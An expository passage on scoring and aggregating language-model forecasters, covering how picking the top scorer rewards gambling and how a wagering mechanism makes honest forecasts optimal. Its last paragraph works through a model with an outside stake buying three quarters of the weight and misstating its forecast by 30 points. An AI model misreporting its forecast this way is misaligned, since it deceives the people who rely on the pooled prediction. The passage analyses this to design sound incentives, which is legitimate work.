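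Selecting the forecaster with the best score can undo the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a coin that is biased two to one, with heads and tails equally likely to be the favoured side. One forecaster always says 67% heads, another always says 33%, and a third always says 50%, which is the correct probability before any toss. All three must commit to their forecasts before the first toss. After 100 tosses, the forecaster who said 50% has the best logarithmic score only about 4% of the time, and the two who gambled on a side split the other wins equally. A developer who keeps the top model from such a contest selects for gambling on events that affect many questions at once, such as the state of the economy.

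Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, let language models choose their own weights by betting. Each model reports a forecast and a wager $w$, and the wagers serve as weights in the pooled forecast. The model then receives

$$w\,(s-b-c\,w),$$

where $s$ is its proper score, $b$ is a baseline that depends only on the others' reports and wagers, and $c$ is a positive constant. The model can't affect $b$, so an honest forecast is best whatever it wagers and whatever the others do. If it expects to beat the baseline by $a$, its best wager is $a/(2c)$, or nothing if $a$ is negative. With $c=0.1$, a model that expects an advantage of 0.04 wagers 0.20, and one that expects 0.01 wagers 0.05, so the first gets 80% of the weight. Under older wagering rules, each would have bet either nothing or as much as possible.

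In tests on question answering and forecasting, models that learned their wagers in this way predicted as well as systems with centrally trained weights. The aggregator did not need access to the models' private information.

The honesty proof assumes that this payment is a model's only incentive. A model with an outside stake can buy influence. Suppose a model with no expected advantage over the baseline joins the two models in the example, wagers 0.75 to get three quarters of the weight, and misstates its forecast by 30 percentage points. Under the Brier score, it loses about 0.12 in expectation, or $12 at $100 per point. Lowering $c$ would make influence more expensive, because the honest models would all wager more and the same share would require a larger bet, but it would also raise the payments that honest models can expect.
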